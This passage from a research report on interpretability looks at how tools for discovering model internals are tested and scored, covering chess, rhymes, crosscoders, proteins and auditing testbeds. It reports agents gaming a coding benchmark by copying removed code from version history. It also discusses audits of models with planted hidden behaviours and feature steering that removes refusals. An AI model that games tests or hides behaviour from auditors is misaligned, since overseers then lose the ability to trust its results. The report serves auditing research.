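In the second model, a version of Gemma, the designers had planted a hidden assumption that the user is female. Neither method found it, but both reported that the model's replies had become shorter and less detailed and sometimes broke off or repeated themselves. One also reported more factual errors, a hypothesis that had 72.0% accuracy and 26.5% frequency. Kempf and colleagues regard these as real side effects of the fine-tuning. Scoring only for the planted assumption, as in AuditBench, would have given both methods zero.

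Kempf and colleagues went back to the replies and found that the model had never expressed the assumption in words on those prompts, so a method that used only the replies could not have found it. Different prompts or the model's activations might have revealed it.

They also compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in which nobody had planted anything. Both methods reported that the newer version used more tables. A direct count confirmed this, with tables in 13.9% of the newer version's replies and 0.7% of the older version's. The difference of 13.2 percentage points is close to the 11.4% frequency that the judge had given the hypothesis, so the measure seems to work for a change this easy to see.

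All these measures grade hypotheses that a method has produced. Kempf and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot assess how many real differences a method missed. If a model has changed in 20 ways, a method that accurately reports three of them can score as well as one that reports all 20. The planted behaviour does give evaluators one known difference to check for, and in the Gemma model this check showed that both methods had missed something.

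### Counting the finds

The table covers the studies discussed so far in which researchers examined a trained network and knew either something its designers had planted or the rules that generated its data. It includes one study that planted words and opinions in the prompts. It leaves out tests on artificial activations, tests that used only ordinary labelled datasets, and work mentioned only in passing. "Unexpected" means that the structure was not among the researchers' initial hypotheses, as far as their papers make clear.

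| Studies | Specified before looking | Unexpected structure | Who noticed it | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues; Hazineh and colleagues; Yuan and Søgaard; Cao and colleagues; Chawla and colleagues; Lee and colleagues; *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*; Du and colleagues; Cardozo and colleagues | The variable, rule or flaw | None | Nobody | Labels, in some cases with interventions |
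| Shai and colleagues | The predicted probabilities | None, though the shape is striking | Theory predicted it | Linear fit |
| Adebayo and colleagues; Farquhar and colleagues; Eyuboglu and colleagues; Plumb and colleagues; Casper and colleagues; Zhong and colleagues (*Pando*); Sheshadri and colleagues; Minder and colleagues; Kocher and colleagues | The kind of thing to find, and in some tests its identity | None established | Nobody | The designers' records |
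| Karvonen and colleagues | A list of board properties | Features for rook threats and for a knight near the back rank | A person reading SAE features | Examples only |
| The experiment with 180 board features | A list of board properties | A feature for a line of white discs | A person reading SAE features | Examples only |
| Nanda and colleagues (Othello) | The board | The "mine or theirs" encoding; legal moves before the board | People | Probes and interventions |
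| Lin and colleagues | The rules of Othello | Many local rules | People | Tracing neurons' effects |
| Nanda and colleagues (addition) | The task | The trigonometric algorithm | People | Removing frequencies |
| Zhong and colleagues (*The Clock and the Pizza*) | The task and the Clock | The Pizza | People | Fit to outputs; isolated circles |
| McCracken and colleagues | The task and earlier accounts | A scheme common to both | People | Proofs; fits to many networks |
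| Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues | The task and earlier accounts | The Pizza's disc in a Clock network | People | Shape of the activations |
| *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* | The task | Multiplication with all frequencies | People | Fourier analysis, since reinterpreted |
| *The Discrete-Log Clock* | The task and earlier accounts | Multiplication through logarithms | People | A different Fourier transform |
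| Chughtai and colleagues | The task | Multiplication of matrices, since disputed | People | Fit to outputs; removing parts |
| Stander and colleagues | The task | Cosets | People, from a histogram | Removing neurons; interventions |
| Wu and colleagues | The task and earlier accounts | Sets of vectors that shuffles rearrange | People | Proofs of accuracy |
| Kempf and colleagues | The planted behaviours | Shorter replies and more factual errors | A tool | Measured length; a judge on new prompts |

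Of the 33 studies covered here, 14 report unexpected structure and 19 do not. This report is not a systematic review, so the proportion is weak evidence about interpretability research as a whole.

Eleven of the 14 mainly concern an algorithm or an encoding, and people noticed all of those. Nine of the 11 come from arithmetic or permutations, but several revise one another, so they amount to fewer than nine separate discoveries. Only two studies found a variable missing from the analysts' list. In both, an SAE supplied the feature and a person recognised what it responded to, but neither study tested whether the network uses it. Kempf and colleagues' study is the only one in which a tool described the unexpected change, which was in the model's replies rather than its internals.

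Two findings could reasonably be coded differently. Chughtai and colleagues may have derived their algorithm from the earlier one before they looked for it in a network, which would make it anticipated. Chawla and colleagues found that one game's board was a rotated copy of another's, which could count as an unexpected encoding. Neither change would affect the number of unlisted variables.

Publication bias could distort these numbers by making unexpected finds look rarer than they are. A study that tests a named variable produces a clear score, which is easy to report even if the test fails. An odd feature with no label is harder to publish because the researchers must first show that it is real. Karvonen and colleagues mention their unlisted features only as examples beside the main results, and other teams may have left theirs out.

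On the other hand, a surprising algorithm makes a better paper than an open-ended search that found nothing. Suppose researchers run 100 open-ended searches and ten succeed. If they publish eight of the successes and nine of the 90 failures, readers see a success rate of 47% (eight of 17 papers) instead of 10%. Some negative results are published, such as the SAE that matched only nine of 180 board features, but its author had a list of features to check against. Someone who searches a network without a list and recognises nothing has no score to report.

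## Discoveries in models that have no answer key

Analysts knew something beforehand about almost every network in that count, such as the rules of a game or a planted bias. A researcher using microscope AI would know much less in advance. She might train a model on millions of medical records and then look inside it for a cause of disease that no doctor has noticed. Nobody could give her an answer key, because that would require already knowing the cause.

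### Why microscope AI depends on discovery

The value of such a model lies in what it has learned that people don't know. Probes need labelled examples, and nobody can label a concept they have never thought of. A tool may therefore have an excellent record of confirming named variables and still be useless for discovering unfamiliar concepts, the purpose that makes microscope AI attractive.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, describe two overlapping sets, $H$ for what humans know and $M$ for what a machine knows. They argue that most interpretability research has looked only at the overlap, although people have most to gain from the part of $M$ outside $H$. In biology, the list of known labels can be short. Proteins contain motifs, short sequence patterns that carry out a function, but biologists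 had curated only about 350 of them in the standard database by 2025, according to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*. Models trained on such a list inherit its biases.

The argument is decisive against probes but weaker against SAEs. An SAE that detects half of the known facts about a board has probably found some unlisted ones too, because it was trained without the list. But it can be expected to find unknown features at the same rate only if they resemble the known ones. On artificial data, SAEs found mostly the common features, and unfamiliar features may well be rarer. Someone also has to recognise what a new feature means, which isn't necessary in tests with labels.

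The researcher can still use some labels. She can't label an unknown cause of a disease, but she can learn from a hospital who has the disease and search for features that predict it. Peng and colleagues recommend SAEs for this kind of search.

### Longer lists of candidates

An alternative to discovery is to have language models write 100,000 candidate concepts and label examples of each, which turns the problem back into confirmation. This is a good plan for many questions, since ordinary words can describe much of what matters in a dataset. But checking 100,000 candidates against 100,000 texts takes ten billion labels, and a search that wide produces many chance matches. The list also can't include a concept that nobody has words for.

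Movva and colleagues compared the two approaches on three real datasets, where the task was to find features of the text that predict an outcome. The outcomes were clicks on headlines from the website Upworthy, star ratings in Yelp restaurant reviews, and the speaker's party in speeches from the US Congress. The Upworthy headlines came in pairs for the same article, and the site had shown each reader one of the two at random.

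The HypotheSAEs method uses an embedding model to turn each text into 1,536 numbers. It then trains an SAE on these numbers and uses a regression to pick 20 features that predict the outcome. A language model describes each feature in words after reading some texts that activate it strongly and others that activate it weakly. Another language model then labels new texts using only the description.

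They also proved how much predictive power a description can lose. Let $Z$ be 1 when a feature is active and 0 otherwise, let $\hat Z$ be 1 when the text fits the description, and let $Y$ be the outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. The *separation score* of the feature is

$$S(Z) = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z=0]\,\big|,$$

and that of the description, $S(\hat Z)$, has the same form. If $P$ and $R$ are the precision and recall with which the description matches the feature, then

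$$\big|S(\hat Z) - S(Z)\big| \le \frac{1-\min(P,R)}{\min\big(\Pr[\hat Z=0],\ \Pr[Z=0]\big)}.$$

Suppose a feature has a separation score of 0.20 and is active in 10% of texts, and its description fits 10% of texts with precision and recall of 0.9. The right-hand side is $0.1/0.9 \approx 0.11$, so the description's score must be at least 0.09. If precision and recall fall to 0.7, the right-hand side rises to 0.33, which is more than 0.20, so the description's score is no longer guaranteed to be positive.

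The table shows how many of each method's 20 hypotheses per dataset were statistically significant on new texts, after a correction for testing 20 at once.

| Method | Source of the hypotheses | Headlines | Yelp | Congress | Total of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | SAE features | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 |
| NLParam | Neurons trained to predict the outcome | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 |
| BERTopic | Clusters of similar texts | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 |
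| HypoGeniC | A language model reading examples | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 |

HypoGeniC comes closest to the critic's proposal. It predicted Yelp ratings slightly better than HypotheSAEs did, but with hypotheses such as "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which nearly restates the rating. On the Congress speeches, HypoGeniC took almost ten hours and cost $11, even though it read only 20,000 of them, while HypotheSAEs took 18 minutes and cost $1.29. The comparison favours SAEs, but it doesn't rule out the critic's approach, because HypoGeniC used GPT-4o-mini, a small model even by the standards of early 2025, and today's models might write much better lists.

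Some of the hypotheses were new to the research literature. An earlier team had used language models to find five hypotheses about the same headlines. When Movva and colleagues controlled for those five, all 15 of theirs remained significant. Headlines that mentioned surprise or shock did better, while headlines about helping a community did worse. For Congress, they generated 100 hypotheses. Of these, 33 were significant, and 28 remained significant after they controlled for 300 partisan phrases from a classic study.

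These findings are about readers and politicians, and were made with the help of a model's internals. Microscope AI is supposed to deliver this kind of knowledge, though these examples are modest. An editor may have known for years that shock attracts clicks. Upworthy chose at random which headline each reader saw, but two headlines usually differ in several ways, so the results don't prove that mentioning shock causes the extra clicks. New pairs of headlines that differ only in whether they mention shock would test this.

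Researchers can also apply the approach to text that language models write. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders* compares the outputs of several models and reports that Grok 4 states its assumptions more carefully than other leading models do.

### New combinations of old ideas

Another reply is that unknown concepts may be combinations of known ones. If so, researchers could probe for the basic parts and build everything else from them. Chess seems to support this, because the 768 facts about which piece stands on which square, together with a few details such as whose turn it is, determine everything about a position.

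The reply is probably right that people can express much of a model's knowledge in familiar terms, but they still have to discover which terms to combine. There are about 14 billion ways to choose just four of those 768 facts. In Othello, the analysts knew the colour of every disc and whose turn it was, yet the first probing study missed the combination of the two that the network used.

The most ambitious attempt to do so used AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program that learned chess only by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had already used probes to show that its network encodes many human chess concepts. Schut and colleagues then searched the network for concepts that people did not have.

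AlphaZero combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. The search ends with one preferred line of play and many rejected ones. Schut and colleagues assumed that some concept explains the preference, and that a direction in the network's activations represents it. Let $z_t^+$ be the activations at step $t$ of the preferred line and $z_t^-$ those at the same step of a rejected line. They looked for the vector $v$ that solves

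$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^\top z_t^+ \ge v^\top z_t^- \ \text{ for all } t \le T.$$

The concept must be at least as strong at every step of the preferred line, and minimising the sum of the absolute values of $v$'s entries keeps $v$ simple. A vector of zeros would meet these conditions, so a working version must also require a positive gap.

Suppose the preferred line produces the activations $(3,5)$ and then $(4,2)$, the rejected line produces $(1,5)$ and then $(2,3)$, and the gap must be at least 1. The solution is $v = (0.5, 0)$, which gives a gap of exactly 1 at both steps and gives the second number no weight. Many patterns would fit two steps by accident, so Schut and colleagues compared each preferred line with several rejected ones that branched off at different points.

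The researchers chose which positions to use in this procedure, although nobody labelled any concepts. They picked positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move, because they expected such positions to involve ideas that the program had learned late.

They then kept only the concepts that were *teachable*, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. To test a concept, they found positions that illustrated it and chose as the student an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of them. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. Students learned much less from random positions in AlphaZero's games than from positions chosen for the concept.

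To test for *novelty*, they ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games through the same network, and extracted a set of basic directions from each collection. Call these $u_i^h$ for the human games and $u_i^a$ for AlphaZero's. The novelty score compares how well $k$ directions from each set can rebuild $v$:

$$\min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^h\Big\rVert^2 \;-\; \min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^a\Big\rVert^2 .$$

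A positive score means that AlphaZero's games describe the concept better. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if its score was positive for every $k$ they tried, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Fewer than 2% of the original candidates passed both tests.

Because this measure of novelty only compares games, it could count an idea as new even if grandmasters understand it but rarely reach a position where it applies. Schut and colleagues therefore also needed to test people.

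### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Four grandmasters took part, all of them current or former world champions. Each first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

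| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| **All four** | **13 of 52 (25%)** | **24 of 51 (47%)** |

All four improved, which is encouraging, but the evidence is weaker than the published standard error suggests. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If each concept counts as one observation, any set of gains that fits those numbers has a standard error of at least about 0.32. The average gain would then be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, compared with seven using the published figure.

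The experiment also had no control group of players who studied AlphaZero's solutions to random positions. After a dozen surprising answers, a strong player may just start to look for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think players this strong are less susceptible because they already look for unusual ideas. They did include such a control when they taught the concepts to earlier versions of AlphaZero, so the evidence that the concepts themselves help is stronger for the networks than for the people.

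In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakened the shelter around Black's king enough for White to give up the queen a few moves later and come out ahead. Without the pawn on h6, the same sacrifice would have lost. Strong players know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but combining them here was new to this grandmaster, who went from solving none of four puzzles on this concept to solving two of four.

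This partly supports the reply about combinations, but nobody has stated exactly what the concept is. Schut and colleagues roughly describe it as using tactical threats to achieve long-term aims, and say that this may not capture the whole idea. They also mapped how the concept relates to familiar ones such as control of space. The grandmasters may have learned something that neither they nor the researchers can yet put into words.

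### Getting knowledge from a model's outputs

The grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's moves without seeing any concept vectors, which suggests that people can get new knowledge more simply, by asking the model for answers without examining its internals. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

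This is new knowledge on a scale that no interpretability study has approached, and people can check it without looking inside the network. Checking a proof doesn't require trusting the system that wrote it, so the method works even if the model is unreliable or deceptive. Where answers are much easier to check than to find, a model's outputs are likely to be a better source of new knowledge than its internals. In mathematics, the case for microscope AI as a source of new results is now much weaker than when Hubinger described the idea in 2019.

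The reply is weaker for models that give answers without reasons. AlphaZero produces moves and evaluations, and a model trained on medical records might produce only a risk score. A doctor could confirm that the score is accurate and still not know which fact about the patients it depends on.

A model that can explain itself may still describe its methods wrongly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the sum at about 92, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding the last digits and carrying the 1.

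A model's internals can also help people choose which of its outputs to study. AlphaZero can generate more games than anyone has time to study, but the concept vectors narrowed them to a small set of positions from which an earlier version of the program learned unusually fast.

### An unexpected plan in rhymed verse

Lindsey and colleagues were also surprised by how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhymes. They gave it the first line of a couplet, about a man who saw a carrot and had to "grab it", and the model's second line compared his hunger to "a starving rabbit". Because the model writes one word at a time, they had expected it to wait until the end of the line to choose a word that rhymed and made sense.

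Their tool, which is related to the SAE, replaces the model's neurons with 30 million features, most of them inactive at any moment. It then draws a graph of how the active features influence one another and the next word. In this graph, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also promoted words leading up to the rhyme, such as "like".

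The graph describes the replacement model, not the original, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the idea on the original. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line suited to "habit" instead. They then took the first lines of 25 other poems and inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break. The model ended its next line with the corresponding word 70% of the time. In the rabbit couplet, a similar change had an effect only at the line break.

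This algorithm was unanticipated, and a strong causal check supports it. It was found in a commercial model in which nobody had planted anything. But it is a selected success, and the method gave the team satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They found planned words in about half of the poems, and they can't tell whether the model wrote the others without planning or their features failed to capture the plan.

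Later work suggests that such planning varies between models. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports planning circuits in other language models that resemble those in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui studied three families of models at more than ten sizes. Linear probes could predict the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in all three families, but interventions showed that only one model, Gemma-3-27B, relied on that information. Probes alone would have suggested planning in many models that don't appear to use the rhyme information at the line break.

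*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter standard, under which a model is planning only if its representation of a future word causes both that word and the earlier words that prepare for it. For example, a plan to write "accountant" would make the model write "an" instead of "a". Some models meet this standard in simple cases. On couplets, they often identify a rhyme early but seldom plan far ahead.

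The discovery is about how a network works. It adds nothing to what we know about poetry, since human poets also choose their rhymes in advance, but it could matter to someone who wants to know how far ahead a model plans.

### Features that only one model has

Comparing two models can narrow an open-ended search without requiring researchers to specify the difference in advance. A *crosscoder* is an SAE trained on the activations of two models at once. The models share one dictionary of features, but each feature has a separate direction in each model. If a feature has a strong direction in one model and almost none in the other, it may mark a difference between them.

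Ordinary crosscoders are poor at finding such differences, because a feature that helps rebuild both models' activations reduces the error more than a feature that helps with only one. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, dealt with this by dividing the dictionary in advance. Their *dedicated feature crosscoder* reserves a set of features $I_A$ for model A and another, $I_B$, for model B, and lets the models share the rest, $I_S$. With $f_i$ as the strength of feature $i$, and $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$ as its directions in the two models, the main part of the training error is

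$$\Big\lVert x^A - \sum_{i \in I_A \cup I_S} f_i\, d_i^A \Big\rVert^2 + \Big\lVert x^B - \sum_{i \in I_B \cup I_S} f_i\, d_i^B \Big\rVert^2 .$$

Features in $I_A$ can't help to rebuild $x^B$, so training has no reason to turn them into shared features.

Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the design on artificial activations with a complete answer key. They created 2,048 concepts as random directions in 256 dimensions and gave each of two imaginary models 51 concepts that the other lacked, 102 in all. They also randomly transformed the second model's directions, since real models of different designs represent the same concept differently. A feature counted as recovering a concept if the cosine similarity between their directions was above 0.8.

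The new design recovered more of the 102 exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder, especially when the dictionary had fewer features than there were concepts. It also usually produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts that it had placed in a reserved set, and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good tradeoff for safety work, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than investigating a harmless one.

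Whether this trade is worthwhile elsewhere depends on how much work each check takes. Suppose, for illustration, that one tool finds 60 of the 102 concepts with 20 false reports, and another finds 80 with 100 false reports. The second tool finds 20 more concepts but makes 80 more false reports, so each extra discovery comes with four wasted checks. That is acceptable if a check means running a chatbot for a few minutes, but not if it means a year in a laboratory.

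They then compared the released models Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from Meta, and Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. They found a Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's views and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. Strengthening the Qwen feature made the model produce propaganda about the Tiananmen Square protests, while reversing it led to a more truthful answer where the unaltered model had refused. Each feature had strong effects in its own model and almost none in the other.

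Jiralerspong and Bricken say they expected to find political features because of earlier work on topics that models avoid, so in this report's terms those features were anticipated structure. They did not expect the feature that controls copyright refusals, which they found in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B while comparing it with a Chinese model from DeepSeek. When they strengthened this feature, the model refused on copyright grounds to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. When they reversed it, the model tried to reproduce copyrighted texts, though it mostly invented the contents.

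This is a good example of unanticipated structure with a causal check, but OpenAI may well have known about the behaviour, since developers commonly train models to refuse certain requests. The search was also not fully open, because a language model had read every feature's description and flagged those that might involve harm, using a list that included censorship, deception and "any other concerning behavioral patterns". A feature for an unfamiliar fact about chemistry might not have passed that filter.

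Most of the features reserved for one model did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour, and the results varied between training runs. Across five runs with different settings or random seeds, the broad feature for Chinese Communist Party views appeared every time and the one for American exceptionalism four times. Narrower features, such as one about the status of Taiwan, appeared in only two or three. Jiralerspong and Bricken also warn that a feature can be exclusive to one model even when the other has the same concept but represents it differently.

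### Proteins

Biology suits microscope AI better than chess or chatbots do, because its rules come from nature and people know only some of them. Protein language models learn from large collections of sequences to predict missing amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Researchers then ask whether the models have learned anything about how proteins fold and work.

Much of the evidence so far comes from rediscovering known structure. *From conservation scores to language models*, a review, reports that in some parts of protein language models, up to 63% of the strongest attention links connect amino acids that lie close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% by chance. The models learned this from sequences alone, but the researchers could measure it only because they already knew the proteins' structures. The review also cautions that the match does not prove the models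 rely on structure to make their predictions.

*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* describes an SAE trained on a model fine-tuned to predict the temperature at which nanobodies (small antibody fragments) unfold. Some of the features associated with high temperatures matched known causes of stability, such as disulfide bonds, which tie parts of a protein together. Others pointed to amino acids whose role nobody had described.

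The matches to known causes make the unfamiliar features more credible, since the same method produced both. But an unfamiliar feature may predict stability without causing it, if it marks a family of nanobodies that are stable for another reason. The study calls these amino acids candidates. To confirm one, a laboratory would have to make the same nanobody with and without it and measure the temperature at which each unfolds.

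## Testbed designs that would reward discovery

Laboratory experiments can confirm an unfamiliar finding, but they are slow and check only one candidate at a time. A testbed could measure how often a tool's unprompted claims are true with less work, if its scoring counted them. On most of the testbeds described so far, reporting an off-list finding doesn't change a tool's score, whether the finding is true or false. None of these testbeds has all the parts that a test of discovery needs, though many of the parts exist separately. Software security has come closest to combining them.

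### Hidden plants and open claims

DARPA, a US defence research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a two-year competition for AI systems that find and repair security flaws without human help. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on automated repair, experts wrote flaws by hand to resemble real ones and planted them in widely used open-source programs. Because the programs were real, they could also contain flaws that nobody had planted, and teams earned points for finding those too. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* reports that teams in the final found 54 of the 70 planted flaws and 18 others that were not planted.

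A similar test for interpretability is still a proposal. Analysts would receive a model and submit any claims about it in their own words. Each claim would include a prediction that could fail, such as "deleting this direction will make the model stop refusing". The organisers would lock all the claims before anyone outside the design team opened the answer key.

The model would contain several planted structures of different kinds, perhaps a hidden preference, a false fact and an unusual method of arithmetic, and the analysts would not know how many. In a search for one planted behaviour, an analyst can stop after the first convincing find and treat everything else as a distraction. If the number is unknown, the analyst always has a reason to keep looking. Because the structures differ in kind, a tool that detects only one kind can't get a high score. One version of the AIxCC score rewarded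 variety more directly, with a multiplier for finding flaws of many classes, as the survey *Direction for Detection* (2024) describes.

The designers would also have to make the plants hard enough to find. Particle physicists faced this problem when they built "black boxes" of simulated collision data, in which contestants had to look for unspecified anomalies. *The LHC Olympics 2020* (2021) describes choosing the difficulty as one of the biggest problems, because the anomalies had to be possible to find but not so easy that existing methods would be enough.

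### Judging a claim that is not on the key

An invented example shows how one could judge a claim about structure that isn't on the planted list. One of *Pando*'s car-buying models may disagree with its planted decision tree on up to one decision in 20, so something other than the tree could be influencing it.

An analyst claims that the model is more likely to buy when the mileage is a multiple of 1,000, and that direction $v$ in layer 12 carries this preference. She predicts that, on new listings where the model is nearly undecided, changing a mileage such as 60,000 to one such as 60,137 will lower the share of purchases by at least five percentage points, and that deleting $v$ will remove at least half of that drop.

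The judge opens the key and finds nothing about round numbers, so the claim is off-list. The judge still uses the key to design the check. If the planted tree has a threshold at 60,100 miles, changing 60,000 to 60,137 could alter the decision for a reason the designers already know. The judge therefore writes 2,000 new pairs of listings in which both mileages fall on the same side of every threshold. As predicted, the model buys 54% of the cars with round mileages and 46% of the others. Deleting $v$ shrinks this gap from eight percentage points to two, also as predicted, while deleting any of 20 random directions leaves it at seven or more.

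The judge then trains five new copies of the model on the same data in a different order. The direction can change between training runs, so the judge uses the analyst's method to find it again in each copy. Four of the five copies show the same preference. If none had, the claim would still be true of the model the analyst studied, but it would describe an accident of one training run. Models trained on other trees also favour round mileages, which suggests that the preference came from the original language model and not from the car data. The judge rules that the claim is true, off-list and inherited, and gives it full credit because the designers had not recorded it.

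Someone other than the designers should make this decision, because the designers know what they meant to plant and may be slow to accept that their model contains something else.

A real finding has gone through a similar process. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, introduced a tool for finding misbehaviour by AI agents without specifying it in advance. A language model first summarises each action an agent takes. The tool then places similar summaries close together on a two-dimensional map and estimates how densely each group of agents fills each part of it. With $K$ groups and $\hat f_g(p)$ as the density of group $g$ at point $p$, it calculates

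$$\Delta_g(p) = \hat f_g(p) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g' \ne g}\hat f_{g'}(p).$$

High values mark actions that one group takes much more often than the others. A person reads examples and decides whether anything is wrong.

On Commit0, a benchmark in which agents must rewrite code that has been removed from a program, the map showed that MiniMax-M2.5 often consulted the program's version history. The agent was copying the missing code, which the history still contained. Zhong and colleagues told the benchmark's maintainers, who removed the history and tested the models again. MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12.5 points each.

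This finding was off-list, and the maintainers confirmed it with an intervention. The evidence is strongest for MiniMax-M2.5. All the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests a test of 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 fell from eight solved tasks to three, while the other models lost only two each. A loss of two could partly reflect ordinary variation between runs.

Zhong and colleagues also measured how many actions a reviewer would have to read, in the order the tool suggests, before reaching a confirmed problem. This measure suits discovery because it doesn't require a complete answer key.

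| Benchmark | Actions read with Hodoscope | Actions read in random order |
|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 91 |
| SWE-bench, with the model iQuest | 3 | 29 |

The Commit0 problem was so common in MiniMax-M2.5's actions that someone reading them at random would have come across it after about six actions, but until then nobody had looked and recognised it. Recognition can be difficult even for a capable model. Claude Opus 4.6 called an agent's reading of the version history on SWE-bench "a routine investigation step" until the team gave it a report of the problem. The ImpossibleBench result is weaker evidence of discovery, because two of *Hodoscope*'s three authors had helped create that benchmark and already knew how agents cheat on it.

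The tool also needs a comparison group that behaves differently, and it may miss something that happens in only one or two runs. It examines agents' actions rather than their activations, but a list of SAE features could be graded the same way, by counting how many features an analyst reads before finding one that passes a causal check.

### Charging for false claims

If a test counts only the share of planted behaviours found, the best strategy is to guess widely. Suppose a model contains ten planted behaviours, all among 200 that safety researchers often discuss. Someone who submits all 200 scores 100% without looking at the model, while a careful analyst who submits eight claims and gets six right scores only 60%. AuditBench allows ten guesses, which rewards the same strategy on a smaller scale.

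A penalty of $\lambda$ for each false claim changes the ranking. If each confirmed claim earns one point and $F$ claims are false, then

$$\text{score} = \text{confirmed claims} - \lambda F.$$

With $\lambda = 0.25$, the guesser scores $10 - 0.25 \times 190 = -37.5$ and the careful analyst $6 - 0.25 \times 2 = 5.5$. The penalty also determines how confident an analyst should be before submitting. A claim with probability $p$ of being right adds to the expected score only if

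$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda},$$

which is 20% for $\lambda = 0.25$, 50% for $\lambda = 1$ and 90% for $\lambda = 9$. The organisers should choose $\lambda$ according to what a wasted check costs them.

AIxCC penalised false submissions only lightly. According to *SoK* (2026), a review of the competition, a team lost a negligible part of its points on a challenge if 90% of its submissions were accurate, 6% if half were, and 13% if 40% were, although *ATLANTIS* (2025), a report on the winning system, says that false submissions significantly lowered the score. The figures in *SoK* fit a multiplier of $1-(1-r)^4$, where $r$ is the share of accurate submissions. If each correct report is worth one point, a team with 12 correct and 12 false reports scores 11.25 and beats a team with 10 correct reports and no false ones, which scores 10. A light penalty is reasonable for software flaws, since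 the organisers can run an input and see whether it triggers the flaw. Checking a claim about a model's internals takes longer, so a test of interpretability should probably penalise false claims more heavily.

Penalizing false claims requires a way to identify them. The causal checks are the main way to do this, but they can pass a false claim by chance. Controls measure how often a tool claims to find a certain kind of structure when none is there.

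| Control | What it contains | What a claim about it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| No-plant control | Everything in the testbed except the plants | The plants are not the source; the claim may be false or may describe an inherited habit |
| Random-weight network | The same design and inputs, but nothing learned | The tool is responding to the inputs or the network's design |
| Decoy | A convincing clue that does not affect the model's output | The analyst relied on the clue without a causal check |

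Analysts should not know which models are controls. If a tool averages 12 claims per planted model and nine per no-plant control, the plants account for only about three of the 12. The other nine could still be true, because both models may have inherited the same behaviors. A random-weight network has no learned behaviors, though SAEs may still find interpretable features in it.

Researchers have used all three kinds of control, though seldom together. Random networks are common in studies of probes and SAEs, and the 2025 auditing game included harmless decoy models. Decoys inside a model are rarer. To build one, designers could mention flattery in many training documents without causing the model to flatter anyone. An SAE might then contain a real feature for flattery, but an analyst who reported flattery as the model's hidden behaviour would lose points.

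### Weighting claims by surprise

Even a confirmed off-list finding may be something that everyone expected. The organisers could ask experts and language models beforehand what the model is likely to contain, and credit each confirmed claim with

$$b = -\log_2 q$$

bits, where $q$ is the probability the forecasters gave it. A claim at even odds would earn 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/64 would earn 6. Since nobody can anticipate every free-form claim, a panel that had seen no results would rate the remaining claims after submission and before the checks.

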